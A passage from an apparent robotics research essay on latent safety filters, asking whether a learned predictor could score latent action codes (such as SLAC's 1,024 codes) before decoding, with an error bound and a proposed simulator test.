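The latent safety filter for the Skittles bag also avoids ranking the policy's proposals, because it switches to a separate safe policy. But that policy learns to pick the command the critic rates highest, so it will also be poor if the critic cannot rank commands within one situation. The wax experiment fits this explanation, since the camera-only filter intervened but its safe policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. A critic trained on a wide range of movements may still rank them better than Bolla's critics ranked 16 similar proposals.

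### Could the same predictor score codes before decoding?

Each of these filters scores commands. If the policy outputs codes, the filter can decode a code $z$ and calculate $V(f(y, d(s,z)))$. It could also calculate $V(G(y,z))$, using a predictor $G$ that takes the code directly. The designer would still state the rule on latent states, but the robot would enforce it on codes. The forward model of a latent action model is already such a predictor, and the option critic of Ascari and colleagues evaluates a skill before it starts. None of the experiments above tested this with learned codes.

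Predicting outcomes directly from codes would save little computation when each code stands for one command, because many decoders are small networks. It would save more when each code covers many commands. SLAC has 1,024 codes that each last 50 control steps, so checking every code command by command would take 51,200 predictions in each situation. The decoder would also need a prediction of the robot's measurements at each step, because it adjusts its commands to them. A predictor for whole codes would need 1,024 predictions, which a graphics processor could compute together, and the results could serve as a state-dependent mask.

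Learned action codes might also help with the shortage of recorded failures. The world model for the Skittles bag needed 150 recordings of a robot spilling candy. A latent action model could instead learn about spills from video of people. But a spill from a human hand may not resemble one from a gripper, so the value of this data is uncertain.

Scoring codes directly would add an error that a command filter does not have, because $G$ may predict a different result from the one that the decoded command produces. If the slope of the value function is at most $L_V$, then

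$$\big|V(G(y,z)) - V(f(y,d(s,z)))\big| \ \le\ L_V\,\big\lVert G(y,z) - f(y,d(s,z))\big\rVert.$$

With $L_V = 2$ and a difference of 0.1 between the two predictions, the threshold would have to rise by 0.2 to rule out additional false permits. With a steep value function, the same difference could require a margin so large that the mask would ban nearly everything, so the smoothing in LatentCBF would help here too. The designer would also have to remeasure the difference after each retraining of the decoder, and a command filter below the decoder would increase it by changing what the robot does.

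A second source of error is that wrist rotation and gripper opening are difficult to recover from video, as Xie and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both reported. If the same code sometimes turns the wrist by 10 degrees and sometimes by 60, a single score cannot be right for both. Long codes make this worse, because the bag may slip before the code ends.

Ranking might be easier for codes than for commands. The 16 blocks in Bolla's test came from one policy in one situation, so many were probably similar, while codebook entries should represent clearly different movements. Researchers could test this in a simulator by decoding and executing each code from the same starting situation and recording whether anything spilled. The AUROC within each situation would show whether the predictor can tell safe codes from unsafe ones or only dangerous situations from harmless ones.
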